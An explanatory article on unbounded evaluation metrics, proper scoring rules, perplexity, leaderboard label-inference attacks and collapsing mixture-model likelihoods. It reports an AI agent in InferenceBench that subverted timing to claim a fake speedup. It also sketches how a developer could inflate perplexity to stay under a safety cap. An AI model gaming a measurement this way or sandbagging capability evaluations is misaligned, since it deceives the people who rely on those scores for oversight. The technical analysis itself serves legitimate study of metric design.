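# Unbounded Evaluation Metrics and How Optimizers Exploit Them

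## What it means for a metric to be unbounded

An unbounded metric is a measure of performance with no finite limit in at least one direction. In *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to make a language model run faster, the score is the speedup over a plain baseline and has no upper limit. One agent submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second because the agent had subverted the measurement without making the model any faster.

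A metric turns performance into a number. A loss is a metric for which lower is better, and training a machine-learning system mostly means adjusting it in small steps so that a loss falls. An optimizer is anything that searches for a better score. The word usually refers to a training algorithm, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also covers picking the best of many outputs and rewriting the instructions a model receives. A person who keeps resubmitting entries to a leaderboard is also searching for a better score, but by hand.

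A singularity of a metric is a point where the score becomes infinite or undefined. An unbounded metric need not have one. Squared error, for example, has no upper limit, but it is finite for every finite forecast and very large only for very bad ones. A bounded metric can also have a singularity. Precision, the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, stays between 0 and 1 wherever it is defined, but it is undefined when the classifier raises no alarms. The worst problems occur when a score grows without limit near a singularity, because a tiny change in behaviour there can move the score more than any amount of real improvement.

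### Four kinds of singularity

Many scores take the logarithm of a probability. If a forecaster gave probability p to the event that then happened, the log score is log p, and with the sign reversed it is called log loss:

log loss = −log p → ∞ as p → 0

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at a probability of one half, 6.9 at one in a thousand, 13.8 at one in a million, and infinite at zero.

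Continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature need a density, which is probability per unit. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over an interval of width w has density 1/w inside that interval, and so

log score = log(1/w) → ∞ as w → 0

If a forecast spreads all its probability evenly over an interval a hundredth of a degree wide, its density there is 100 per degree, since density times width must equal one. Narrowing the interval raises the density without limit, so a log score based on density has no upper bound, whereas the log of a probability can never exceed zero.

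Ratio metrics divide one measured quantity by another, and they diverge when the lower one vanishes:

speedup = old time / new time → ∞ as new time → 0

If a score is inversely proportional to running time, halving the time of a ten-second job doubles the score, and getting the clock to read one microsecond multiplies it by ten million. Percentage error divides by the true value, so a forecast of 1 when the true value is 0.001 is off by 99,900 per cent, although the two numbers differ by less than one.

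Some expressions have no value at all, finite or infinite, and 0/0 is the simplest. *InferenceBench* computes the time per output token as

(time of last token − time of first token) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply. A one-token reply puts zero underneath, and zero on top as well if the clock stops when that token arrives. Standard computer arithmetic returns a special value for 0/0, "not a number" or NaN, and the consequences then depend on the scoring code. Any test of whether NaN is less than or greater than something comes out false, so a check that rejects scores below a minimum lets NaN through. In Python, the maximum of a list containing NaN and 1 depends on which of them comes first.

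Rounding can also make a metric infinite when its true value is finite. Numbers too large for the computer's format overflow to infinity, and numbers too small become zero. For example, a program that multiplies together the probabilities of 600 tokens, each of them 1/4, gets exactly zero in double precision. The log loss then comes out infinite, when the right answer is about 832. Adding the logarithms instead avoids this problem. Evaluations also need a rule for scoring runs that don't produce a valid value. *InferenceBench* gives runs without a computable speed the baseline score of 1×, so a server that crashes scores better than one that works but runs slower than the baseline.

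### Why direction matters

When a metric can improve without limit, an optimizer is drawn toward ever better scores. For example, halving the width of a density forecast adds log 2, about 0.69, to the log score each time the true value still falls inside, no matter how narrow the forecast already is. An optimizer is instead pushed away from forecasts where the metric can worsen without limit. The penalty −log p has slope −1/p, so this push gets stronger as the forecast probability p approaches zero.

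The standard theory builds in this asymmetry. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write scores as rewards. For forecasts over a finite list of outcomes, they call a score regular if it is always finite, except that it may be minus infinity when an outcome with a forecast probability of zero occurs. A regular score can never be plus infinity. However, the sign alone does not show whether an infinite score is good or bad, because both conventions are in use. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point this out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* and note that most recent work treats scores as penalties to minimize.

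An infinite penalty can be harmful in at least three cases, even though one might expect any sensible optimizer to avoid it.

Normalization, the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, stops a forecaster from raising every probability at once. If the scoring code does not enforce it, a forecaster can put 1 on every outcome and get a perfect log loss of zero whatever happens. Putting 1,000 on every outcome gives −6.9, and larger numbers lower the loss without limit. The loss is still infinite if the forecaster puts zero on the outcome that occurs, so without the check it is unbounded in both directions.

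Sometimes people want a high loss. An attacker trying to make a classifier fail, for example, is maximizing its loss. A less obvious case comes from AI policy. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text and use the result to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for Anthropic (Kaplan, 2026), describes the proposal as a set of common limits that each laboratory would commit not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a given milestone. Lower loss indicates a stronger model, so a developer that wanted to stay within such a limit would have a reason to prefer a higher loss.

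An entrant in a forecasting contest may still choose to risk an infinite loss if only first place wins a prize. Suppose the entrant believes that each of ten independent events has a 90 per cent chance of happening. Forecasting 90 per cent for each yields a total log loss of 1.05 if all ten happen. Forecasting 100 per cent for each yields zero if all ten happen, which has a probability of about 35 per cent, and infinity otherwise. The expected loss is therefore infinite, but for this entrant an infinite loss is no worse than finishing second. Against many competitors, a 35 per cent chance at a perfect score may be the best entry available.

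### Scores for probability forecasts

The gamble pays because the prize depends on rank. Under the plain average score honesty would have been the better policy, and statisticians have a name for scores with this property. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty on a forecast P when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel call the scoring rule proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

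and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A forecaster who believes Q and wants a low expected penalty can then do no better than to report Q.

Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and reporting certainty gives 0.30. The expected log loss is 0.61 for the honest report and infinite for certainty. Both rules favour honesty, but log loss penalizes the same exaggeration far more. Gneiting and Raftery show that rewarding forecasters with the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with no logarithm or square, is improper. Under that rule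 the same forecaster should announce that rain is certain.

For continuous quantities the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It takes the forecast's cumulative distribution F(x), the probability that the quantity is at most x, and compares it at every threshold x with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value y is at or below the threshold x, and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore adds up a Brier score for each yes-or-no question of the form "will it be at most x?". If the forecast puts all its probability on a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the observed value, as Gneiting and Raftery note. The best possible CRPS is zero, so an extremely narrow forecast can't earn an infinite reward. The CRPS has no upper limit, because a forecast can miss by any distance.

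KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a distribution q and a reference p it is

KL = Σ q log(q / p)

with the sum running over all outcomes. If q is the truth and p the forecast, this is the extra log loss that the forecaster pays on average for not knowing the truth. With a true chance of rain of 0.7, a forecast of one half costs 0.69 and the honest one 0.61, and the divergence is the difference, about 0.08. Engineers also use it as a leash during training, to measure how far a model has drifted from its starting point. It inherits the singularity of the logarithm: if q gives any probability to something that p rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite.

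### Perplexity, worked on ten tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average log loss per token. Lower is better, and a model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

Suppose a model reads a ten-token text and gives probability 1/2 to four of the tokens, 1/4 to three, 1/8 to two and 1/16 to the last. In base 2, the losses per token are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits respectively. The total is 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20 bits, or an average of 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Now suppose the probability of the tenth token falls while those of the first nine stay the same.

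| Probability of the tenth token | Total log loss (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 20 | 4 |
| about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) | 36 | 12.1 |
| about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) | 56 | 48.5 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Lowering one token's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion quadruples the perplexity of a ten-token text, though no one reading the model's output would notice the difference. A tiny probability matters less in a longer text, since a single token with a loss of 40 bits adds only 0.00004 bits to the average over a million tokens. But if the model gives any token in the text a probability of zero, the perplexity is infinite, however long the text is and even if the model predicts every other token perfectly. Two models that each have one such zero therefore tie at infinity, even if one is much better on the other tokens.

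Another weakness of perplexity per token is that models split text into tokens differently. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total log loss in base 2 by the number of bytes of text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed such a measure in *Byte Language Models* to compare models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, against models with a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces. They put a typical word piece at around four bytes, so the ten tokens above would make up 40 bytes, and their total loss of 20 bits would be 0.5 bits per byte. A byte-level model with the same total loss would predict the text equally well, but its perplexity would be 1.41 per byte, compared with 4 per token. Dividing by bytes makes the comparison fair, but a zero probability still makes the result infinite.

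### What each kind of evidence can establish

A singularity in a metric's formula becomes a practical problem only when an optimizer finds a way to exploit it. Wahi distinguishes what a method can represent from what a particular optimizer discovers, which explains why proofs and experiments answer different questions. A proof can show that an exploit exists, meaning some forecast or model that gets an extreme score without deserving it, without showing how hard that exploit is to find. For example, a standard language model gives some positive probability to every text its builders have not excluded, so it could in principle produce almost any cheating output, but many are so improbable that no practical amount of sampling would produce them.

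Training experiments show whether an optimizer finds an exploit. If it does, that is strong evidence about that optimizer with that budget and starting point. Failure to find one is weaker evidence, since a longer run or a better search might have succeeded. The experimenter also needs a second measure of quality, because reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In Wahi's account, the sign of reward hacking is a measured score that rises while independently assessed performance falls. Looking for that pattern misses some cases, because an exploit may be present from the start or may leave real quality unchanged.

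Field cases show that exploitation happens under real rules, which people wrote for other purposes and entrants read with their own interests in mind. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge whose organizers applied the log score to densities even though the quantities being predicted took discrete values. This encouraged entrants to put artificially high densities on those values. Such cases are poor evidence of how often exploitation happens, because nobody writes up contests in which nothing went wrong or exploits that no one noticed.

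## Proofs about log scores and perplexity

The log score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants a good score and the forecast's probabilities sum to one. The proof assumes both conditions, and people who game log loss or perplexity usually break one of them.

### Why honesty pays

Let q be the true probability of each outcome, and let r be the number that the forecaster reports for it. Take every q to be positive. Reporting r instead of q raises the expected log loss by

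Σ q ln(q / r)

which is the KL divergence. To show that this is never negative, one fact about logarithms is enough: ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = r/q gives

Σ q ln(q / r) ≥ Σ q (1 − r/q) = 1 − Σ r

If the reported numbers sum to one, the right-hand side is zero, so no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. Equality holds only if r = q for every outcome, so the log score is strictly proper.

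Normalization matters only in the last step, but without it the result fails completely. Let Z be the sum of the reported numbers. Dividing each of them by Z gives an ordinary forecast p, and

−ln r = −ln p − ln Z

The forecaster's loss is therefore the loss of an ordinary forecast minus ln Z, whatever happens. Putting 1 on each of n outcomes gets a perfect score because an even forecast has a loss of ln n, and ln Z is also ln n. Replacing each 1 with a larger number c adds ln c to the score, which grows without limit as c increases.

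If a forecast's probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, none can exceed one, so its log score cannot exceed zero. The score has no lower limit. For any M > 0, a forecast can assign probability e^(−M) to the outcome that occurs and the remaining probability to the other outcomes, which gives a score of −M.

The same bounds apply to perplexity, so a normalized model cannot have a perplexity below 1. An unnormalized model's perplexity equals that of its normalized counterpart divided by the geometric mean of Z over the tokens. Any perplexity below 1 proves that something is wrong, but smaller violations are harder to spot. If the numbers sum to 1.05 at each position, a true perplexity of 20 becomes 19.05, which looks like an ordinary improvement. Organizers of contests scored on log loss, such as OpenAI's Parameter Golf for small language models, therefore need to check the sums as well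 as the score.

The plain log score stops favouring honesty when forecasters are free to submit inconsistent numbers, so a theorem from philosophy that seems to protect it does not apply. The theorem is that, under a continuous strictly proper score, any forecast that breaks the rules of probability scores strictly worse, whatever happens, than some forecast that obeys them. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2023) gives the exact conditions for this result. One repair to the log score is to treat each outcome as its own yes-or-no question, which adds a penalty of −ln(1 − r) for every outcome that did not happen, where r is the number reported for that outcome. Reporting 1 for everything then incurs an infinite penalty. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, prefers to leave inconsistent forecasts unscored.

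### The locality theorem

The repaired score depends on the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen, whereas the plain log score depends only on the probability of the outcome that did, a property statisticians call locality. It is a theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, every local and strictly proper penalty is a positive multiple of log loss, plus an amount that may vary with the outcome but not with the forecast.

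John McCarthy reported a version of this result in 1956, and Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved it for smooth scores in 1966. Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007) credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Statisticians often credit Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) instead, as does *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024).

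McCutcheon gives a short proof. Let f(x) be the penalty when the forecaster gave probability x to the outcome that happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that three outcomes have probabilities a, b and 1 − a − b. Starting from the honest report, shifting a sliver of probability from the second outcome to the first changes the expected penalty at the rate

a f′(a) − b f′(b)

where f′ is the slope of f. If honesty is best, this rate must be zero, since otherwise a small shift in one direction would help. So a f′(a) = b f′(b) whenever a and b leave some room for a third outcome. Any two probabilities below one can each be compared in this way with a third that is small enough to fit beside both. It follows that x f′(x) is the same number, say −k, for all x. The only functions with slope −k/x are −k ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon also shows that f need not be smooth, as long as the penalty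 always falls when the probability rises.

The argument needs the third outcome. With only two, the reports are x and 1 − x, and the condition only relates the slope at x to the slope at 1 − x. The squared penalty (1 − x)² satisfies this condition. McCutcheon constructs another penalty that does too, by adding 3 to (1 − x)² when x is below one third, 1 when x is between one third and two thirds, and 0 when x is above two thirds. This penalty is local and strictly proper, has two jumps, and never exceeds 4.

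For three or more outcomes, then, a strictly proper score that is local cannot be bounded, so a designer who wants a bounded one has to let it depend on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. McCutcheon objects to this dependence with an example in which someone rolls a die only if a coin of uncertain bias lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die would show a six one time in three and Beatrice one time in two. The coin lands heads. Summed over the three outcomes (heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six), Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled.

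A non-local score can rank two forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose one student assigns probability 0.50 to the correct answer and 0.50 to a single wrong answer, while another assigns 0.45 to the correct answer and splits the rest evenly between two wrong ones. Their summed Brier penalties are 0.50 and 0.45, so the student with less confidence in the correct answer gets the better score. Bickel expects students to find such results unfair, but in practice they rarely change the rankings much. He compared the rules on five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers. The rank correlation between quadratic and log scores fell as low as 0.906 on single questions, but was 0.991 on total exam scores.

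Locality also lets us score a forecast without computing the probability of every possible outcome, a practical advantage that matters more for language models. McCutcheon considers a knockout tournament with 64 players, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. A forecaster can give a probability for each of the 63 matches as it comes up, and the 63 log losses add up to the log loss on the whole tournament. Text works the same way. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 can form about 8 × 10⁴⁶ different texts, but the log loss of a text is just the sum of its token losses.

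Brier scores do not add up like this. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster wins by 0.484 to 0.5 if we add the scores for the two cities, but loses by 0.844 to 0.75 if we score the four combinations of weather together.

*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) weakens the locality requirement by letting a score depend on the probabilities of the outcome that happened and a few designated neighbouring outcomes. This admits the log score and a family of other rules, which *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) points out need no normalization constant. Multiplying every reported number by 1,000 doesn't change the score under these other rules.

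### The dispute over infinite penalties

Shuford, Albert and Massengill did not think their theorem settled which score to use. They called the log score impossible to realize in practice and asked, in a passage McCutcheon quotes, "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that, under the log score, calling a very rare event impossible is "an unforgivable sin".

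Defenders of the log score reply that giving zero probability to an event that happens deserves an infinite loss. McCutcheon argues that someone who did this would in theory take and lose any number of bets against the event. Pruss argues that no ordinary evidence could correct the mistake, because Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities by factors that reflect the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. A third argument is that differences in log loss match how evidence shifts the odds between theories. If one theory gave an event probability 0.6 and another gave it 0.3, their log losses differ by ln 2 when the event happens, and the odds of the first theory against the second double. Bickel calls the log score the only rule that fits this use of evidence. On this view, an infinite loss means that the data have ruled a theory out.

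These arguments concern a probability of exactly zero. Selten's more troublesome objection is that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. He calls it hypersensitive, meaning that two forecasts without any zeros can be arbitrarily close together and still differ in expected score by an arbitrarily large amount when one of them is true.

McCutcheon answers with the example of a fair coin that has a true chance of 10⁻⁵ of landing neither heads nor tails. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10⁻¹⁰ loses on average only about 0.00015 bits per toss compared with the truth, and one who puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰ loses about 0.0015 bits. The loss becomes large only for an estimate like 10 to the power of minus one billion, which loses about 33,000 bits per toss on average. McCutcheon considers that a fair penalty for such a bad estimate.

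The reply is correct about average scores, but contests and leaderboards rank people by the scores they actually get. If the coin lands on its edge, the forecaster who said 10⁻¹⁰ falls 16.6 bits behind the one who said 10⁻⁵. A forecaster who gained 0.01 bits on each of the other tosses would need 1,660 of them to make up the loss. Selten argued that people rarely have good theoretical grounds for choosing between two such probabilities, yet the choice can decide which of two theories wins.

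Selten also wanted a score to be symmetric between rival theories, so that the expected penalty for believing p when q is true equals the penalty for believing q when p is true. The Brier score has this property and the log score does not. For a yes-or-no event, forecasting 1/2 when the true probability is 1/4 adds 0.131 to the expected log loss, while the reverse mistake adds 0.144. McCutcheon replies that the Brier score's symmetry fails when forecasters combine questions. Suppose two independent events have probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. One person forecasts 1/2 for both, and another forecasts 1/4 for both, so each gets one event right and makes one of the two mistakes on the other. Scored on the four joint outcomes, their expected Brier penalties are 0.750 and 0.766, although the two mistakes are equally bad under Selten's principle.

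*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favors local scores but grants that locality alone does not show which kind of score is preferable. A construction by Pruss suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Pruss starts with a bounded score and makes the penalty infinite only when an outcome that the forecaster called impossible occurs. The result is still strictly proper. So a designer can penalize false claims of impossibility infinitely and still treat 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ as nearly the same, though the score is no longer local. Pruss does not recommend the rule for general use. Selten's worry about tiny probabilities is the more serious one for anyone who optimizes a score, since they can produce tiny probabilities on purpose.

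### Reading hidden labels from one score

In many machine-learning contests, entrants submit probabilities for a set of test items, and a website returns the average log loss against secret labels. An entrant can choose the probabilities so that they can work out the labels from this one number.

Suppose each label is 0 or 1. Let u be the submitted probability of a 1, and let v = u/(1 − u) be the corresponding odds. An item costs ln(1 + v) if its label is 0, and ln(1 + v) − ln v if its label is 1. For N items,

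average log loss = [Σ ln(1 + v) − Σ₁ ln v] / N

where Σ₁ runs only over the items labelled 1. The attacker chose the odds and so knows the first sum. The score therefore reveals the sum of the log-odds of the items labelled 1. If every set of items has a different sum, it reveals the labels too.

Powers of two have this property, since every whole number has only one binary form. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses odds of 2, 4, 16 and so on. For three items, the submitted probabilities are 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17, and the log-odds are ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 4 ln 2. Each of the eight possible labelings then gives a different score.

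| Labels of the three items | Sum of log-odds, in units of ln 2 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.847 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.616 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.385 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.154 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.923 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.692 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.461 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.230 |

A reported loss of 0.692 means the labels are 1, 0, 1. The attacker can then submit those labels as certainties and get a perfect score without looking at the items.

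The odds can also be prime numbers. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five items and odds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Undoing the logarithm of the score yields the product of the odds of the items labelled 1. If that product is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth items have label 1. Primes grow slowly, which keeps the probabilities moderate, but the possible scores are close together, so the attacker needs a very precise value.

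The unlimited range of log loss matters when the reported score is rounded or noisy. In the table, neighbouring scores are 0.231 apart, so an error of up to 0.115 doesn't stop the attack. If the error can be as large as 1, the attacker needs gaps of more than 2 and must raise the log-odds to slightly over 6, 12 and 24. The submission then gives the third item a probability of about 4 in 100 billion of being a 0. For N labels and errors up to τ, the largest log-odds must be about 2ᴺNτ. Ten labels with errors up to 1 would require a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴⁴⁷, which is far too small for a double-precision number. The same work proves that a single submission cannot avoid this growth. In simulations with double-precision arithmetic, the method recovered all the labels for up to 12 items when the noise was 0.01, but for only up to 6 when it was 1.

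Clipping limits how far apart an attacker can push the scores of different labelings. Suppose the website raises probabilities below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers those above 0.9 to 0.9. In the three-item example, the odds for the third item fall from 16 to 9. The scores for the labelings 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 then differ by only 0.039, so an error of 0.02 is enough to make the attacker confuse them. An attacker who knows the limits can do better by rescaling the log-odds to 0.55, 1.10 and 2.20, the largest value that clipping allows. The attack then tolerates errors of up to 0.09.

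Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, proves a general limit by counting. If a website clips probabilities to between γ and 1 − γ, the average loss can vary by at most ln((1 − γ)/γ). For yes-or-no labels, all 2ᴺ possible scores must fit into that range with gaps of at least 2τ, so

2ᴺ − 1 ≤ ln((1 − γ)/γ) / 2τ

With scores accurate to within 0.005, a very loose limit of γ = 10⁻¹⁵ allows at most 11 labels per submission. Tightening γ to 0.01 only reduces this maximum to 8. For the Brier score, which varies by at most 1, the maximum is 6.

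A bounded score therefore leaks less label information per submission, but still leaks some. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that an attacker can recover every label at once even from squared error, if they see its exact value. It also shows how to replace the last layer of any neural network so that the network outputs numbers the attacker chose. Requiring entrants to submit a working model instead of a list of predictions therefore does not prevent the attack.

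Whitehill tried the method in a 2017 Kaggle contest to classify cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and returned the log loss on all 512 test images. Whitehill probed at most six images at a time and gave each category a probability of one third for the images he had not yet probed, so that he could subtract their known contribution to the loss. Although clipping slowed the attack, he recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions. He reached a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants without training a classifier. The organizers then based the final ranking on a larger test set, for which he had only guesses, and he dropped to 225th.

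### What the proofs leave open

Unnormalized outputs remain a risk partly because the log score is local. Perplexity uses only one probability per token, so an evaluator cannot tell from those values whether all the probabilities at a position sum to one. To check, the evaluator needs all 49,152 probabilities at every position, or control of the code that produces them.

Strict propriety also doesn't prevent label inference, because an attacker's probing submissions don't need to score well. Labels can still leak wherever people can repeatedly see precise scores on the same hidden data. Aggarwal et al. suggest randomly flipping some labels before computing the score, or scoring a random subset of the items.

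Raising the loss is even easier, because normalization limits only how good a log score can get. A developer who wanted to double a model's perplexity on a text of a million tokens, perhaps to stay within a cap like those prompted by Pachocki's proposal, could multiply the probability of a single token by 2^(-1,000,000). If that token had a probability of one in a thousand, the change would affect at most one in a thousand samples at that position and none of the model's other predictions. Anyone who looked at the individual losses would notice it immediately. The developer could instead divide the probabilities of 100,000 tokens by 1,024 each, which also doubles the perplexity and avoids a single extreme value, but changes the model's predictions in many more places.

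## Proofs about probability densities

Normalization keeps the log score of a discrete forecast at or below zero, but it puts no upper limit on the log of a density. If the true distribution has a density, an honest forecast still has the best expected score. The proof works with integrals in place of sums, and a forecaster who concentrates probability on a very narrow interval will usually miss. An optimizer can exploit the missing limit when the exact positions of the outcomes are predictable, as they are with data it has already seen, quantities that often take the same round values, and data that lie on a thin surface inside a larger space.

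### A mixture that collapses onto one point

Statisticians first met the problem in mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of several bell curves. Chen (2016), in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*, traces their use to Karl Pearson, who in 1894 fitted two curves to measurements of 1,000 crabs from Naples because the crabs seemed to belong to two species. The usual way to fit such a model today is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the observed data the highest total log density. With two components the model is

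p(x) = (1 − w) N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w N(x; μ₂, σ₂²)

where N is the bell curve with the given mean and variance, and w is the weight of the second component.

Now centre the second component exactly on one data point, x₁, and let its width σ₂ shrink. A bell curve's peak has height 1/(σ₂√(2π)), so the log density at x₁ is at least

ln w − ln σ₂ − 0.92 → ∞ as σ₂ → 0

Each tenfold narrowing of the spike adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm). The first component still covers the other points, so their log densities stay finite however narrow it becomes.

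Suppose the data are 100 points from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the intended fit is that curve. Giving the spike a weight of 1/100 lowers the total log-likelihood of the other 99 points by about 1.0 nats, and the small weight lowers the log-likelihood of x₁ by 4.6. Adding the spike therefore gives a higher total log-likelihood once −ln σ₂ exceeds 5.6, which means a width below 0.0037. This threshold applies when x₁ is at the centre of the data, which is the hardest case. For a point two standard deviations out, a width of 0.027 is enough.

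A sensible fit is much harder to beat when the data require both components. Suppose 50 points cluster around −5 and 50 around 5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. If one component narrows to a spike, the other must widen to cover both groups. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.94 nats per point, and the spike has to be about 10⁻⁴² wide to make up the loss. Double-precision arithmetic can represent such a width, so the collapsed fit can still reach a higher likelihood.

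In 1956, Kiefer and Wolfowitz described a mixture whose likelihood has no finite maximum, and Day noted in 1969 that every point in a sample creates a singularity of this kind. Chen finds that researchers still often assume that the plain maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the truth as data accumulate. Chen also notes that the optimizer moves a component's centre onto a data point that is already there. This answers the argument that the problem can be ignored because a data point has zero probability of landing exactly on a centre.

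### Repairs for mixtures

The simplest fix is to give all components the same unknown width σ. Narrowing one component around a single point then narrows all the others too. As σ shrinks, a point at distance r from the nearest centre loses about r²/2σ² nats, which grows much faster than the −ln σ that each point can gain. Chen proves that the estimate is then consistent if the number of components is known. *On consistency of the MLE under finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* (2025) covers the same fix for families other than the bell curve.

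Real groups often differ in width. In 1985 Hathaway proposed a lower limit on the ratio of any two widths, so that one component can't become a spike while another stays broad. The likelihood then has a finite maximum, and the estimate is consistent as long as the true widths satisfy the limit. The analyst has to guess a safe limit, but *Strong consistency of MLE for finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* shows that the limit can loosen as the sample grows. With n points, the permitted ratio can shrink like exp(−nᵈ) for any d between 0 and 1, but consistency fails if it shrinks faster than exp(−n).

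The example with two groups shows why the boundary lies there. A spike at the width limit gains about nᵈ nats, while the loss from abandoning a group grows in proportion to n. But the guarantee is for large samples. With 100 points and d = 1/2, the limit is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, and in the example with a single bell curve, a spike of that width still scores 4.4 nats higher than the fit without a spike. The spike carries only 1 per cent of the weight, so the fitted distribution is close to the true one everywhere else.

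Penalized likelihood instead subtracts an amount that grows as any width shrinks. One penalty that Chen suggests, for each component, is

(σ⁻² + ln σ²) / n

For 100 points, the penalty is 0.01 nats at a width of 1 and about 730 nats at a width of 0.0037, where the spike would otherwise have tied with the competing fit. Chen proves that the resulting estimate is consistent, with no assumption about the ratio of the true widths. The proof uses the fact that when points are drawn from a bounded density, only a number of order log n can fall in a very short interval. A penalty can therefore outweigh what those points gain from a spike and still be negligible compared with the evidence from the whole sample. Chen also advises measuring σ relative to the spread of the data, since otherwise the penalty depends on the units.

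A newer approach, in *Strong consistency of pseudo-likelihood parameter estimator for univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2025), starts from a preliminary density estimate that stays bounded. The proof shows that each component's weight divided by its width is also bounded, provided that some component with positive weight stays wide. A component's weight must therefore approach zero as its width does. Since the height of a spike is proportional to the ratio of weight to width, the spike cannot grow without limit.

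### When local search stops in time

Many people fit mixtures without any of these repairs and get sensible answers. They typically use the EM algorithm, which alternates between dividing each point among the components and refitting each component to its share. EM climbs to a nearby local maximum instead of searching for the highest point overall. Chen acknowledges that the best of the non-degenerate local maxima is a locally consistent estimate and that it has worked well in practice. Another option is to start EM from a consistent estimate, perhaps one based on averages and other moments, as Pearson's was.

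This defence works best when every component has a distinct group to describe and the search starts near the right answer. In the example with two groups, a search that starts from the fit describing both groups would have to lower the log-likelihood by tens of nats before a spike began to raise it, and a method that only moves uphill will not do that. When the data come from a single bell curve, the second component has no separate group to describe, and the barrier is at most a few nats. Once that component's width falls well below the distance between the point it is centred on and the nearest neighbour, it covers only that point, and the next refit shrinks its width almost to zero.

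The defence also fails if an analyst runs the search from many starting points and keeps the run with the highest likelihood. If any run collapsed, a collapsed run will have the highest likelihood, and the analyst will keep it unless they exclude collapsed runs by hand. A test on fresh data would expose the collapse, because new points miss the spike and the log-likelihood of each falls by 0.01 nats in the example.

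Neural networks that predict their own variance have the same singularity, and their designers often rely on indirect protection. *This Time is Different* (2025) describes a time-series model whose forecasts are mixtures of bell-shaped curves with heavier tails. Its training loss includes a term for the error of the average forecast, and the paper conjectures that this term helps the model avoid degenerate solutions. The term improved point forecasts without hurting the probabilistic ones, but that result doesn't show whether the model would have collapsed without it.

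### Units and round numbers

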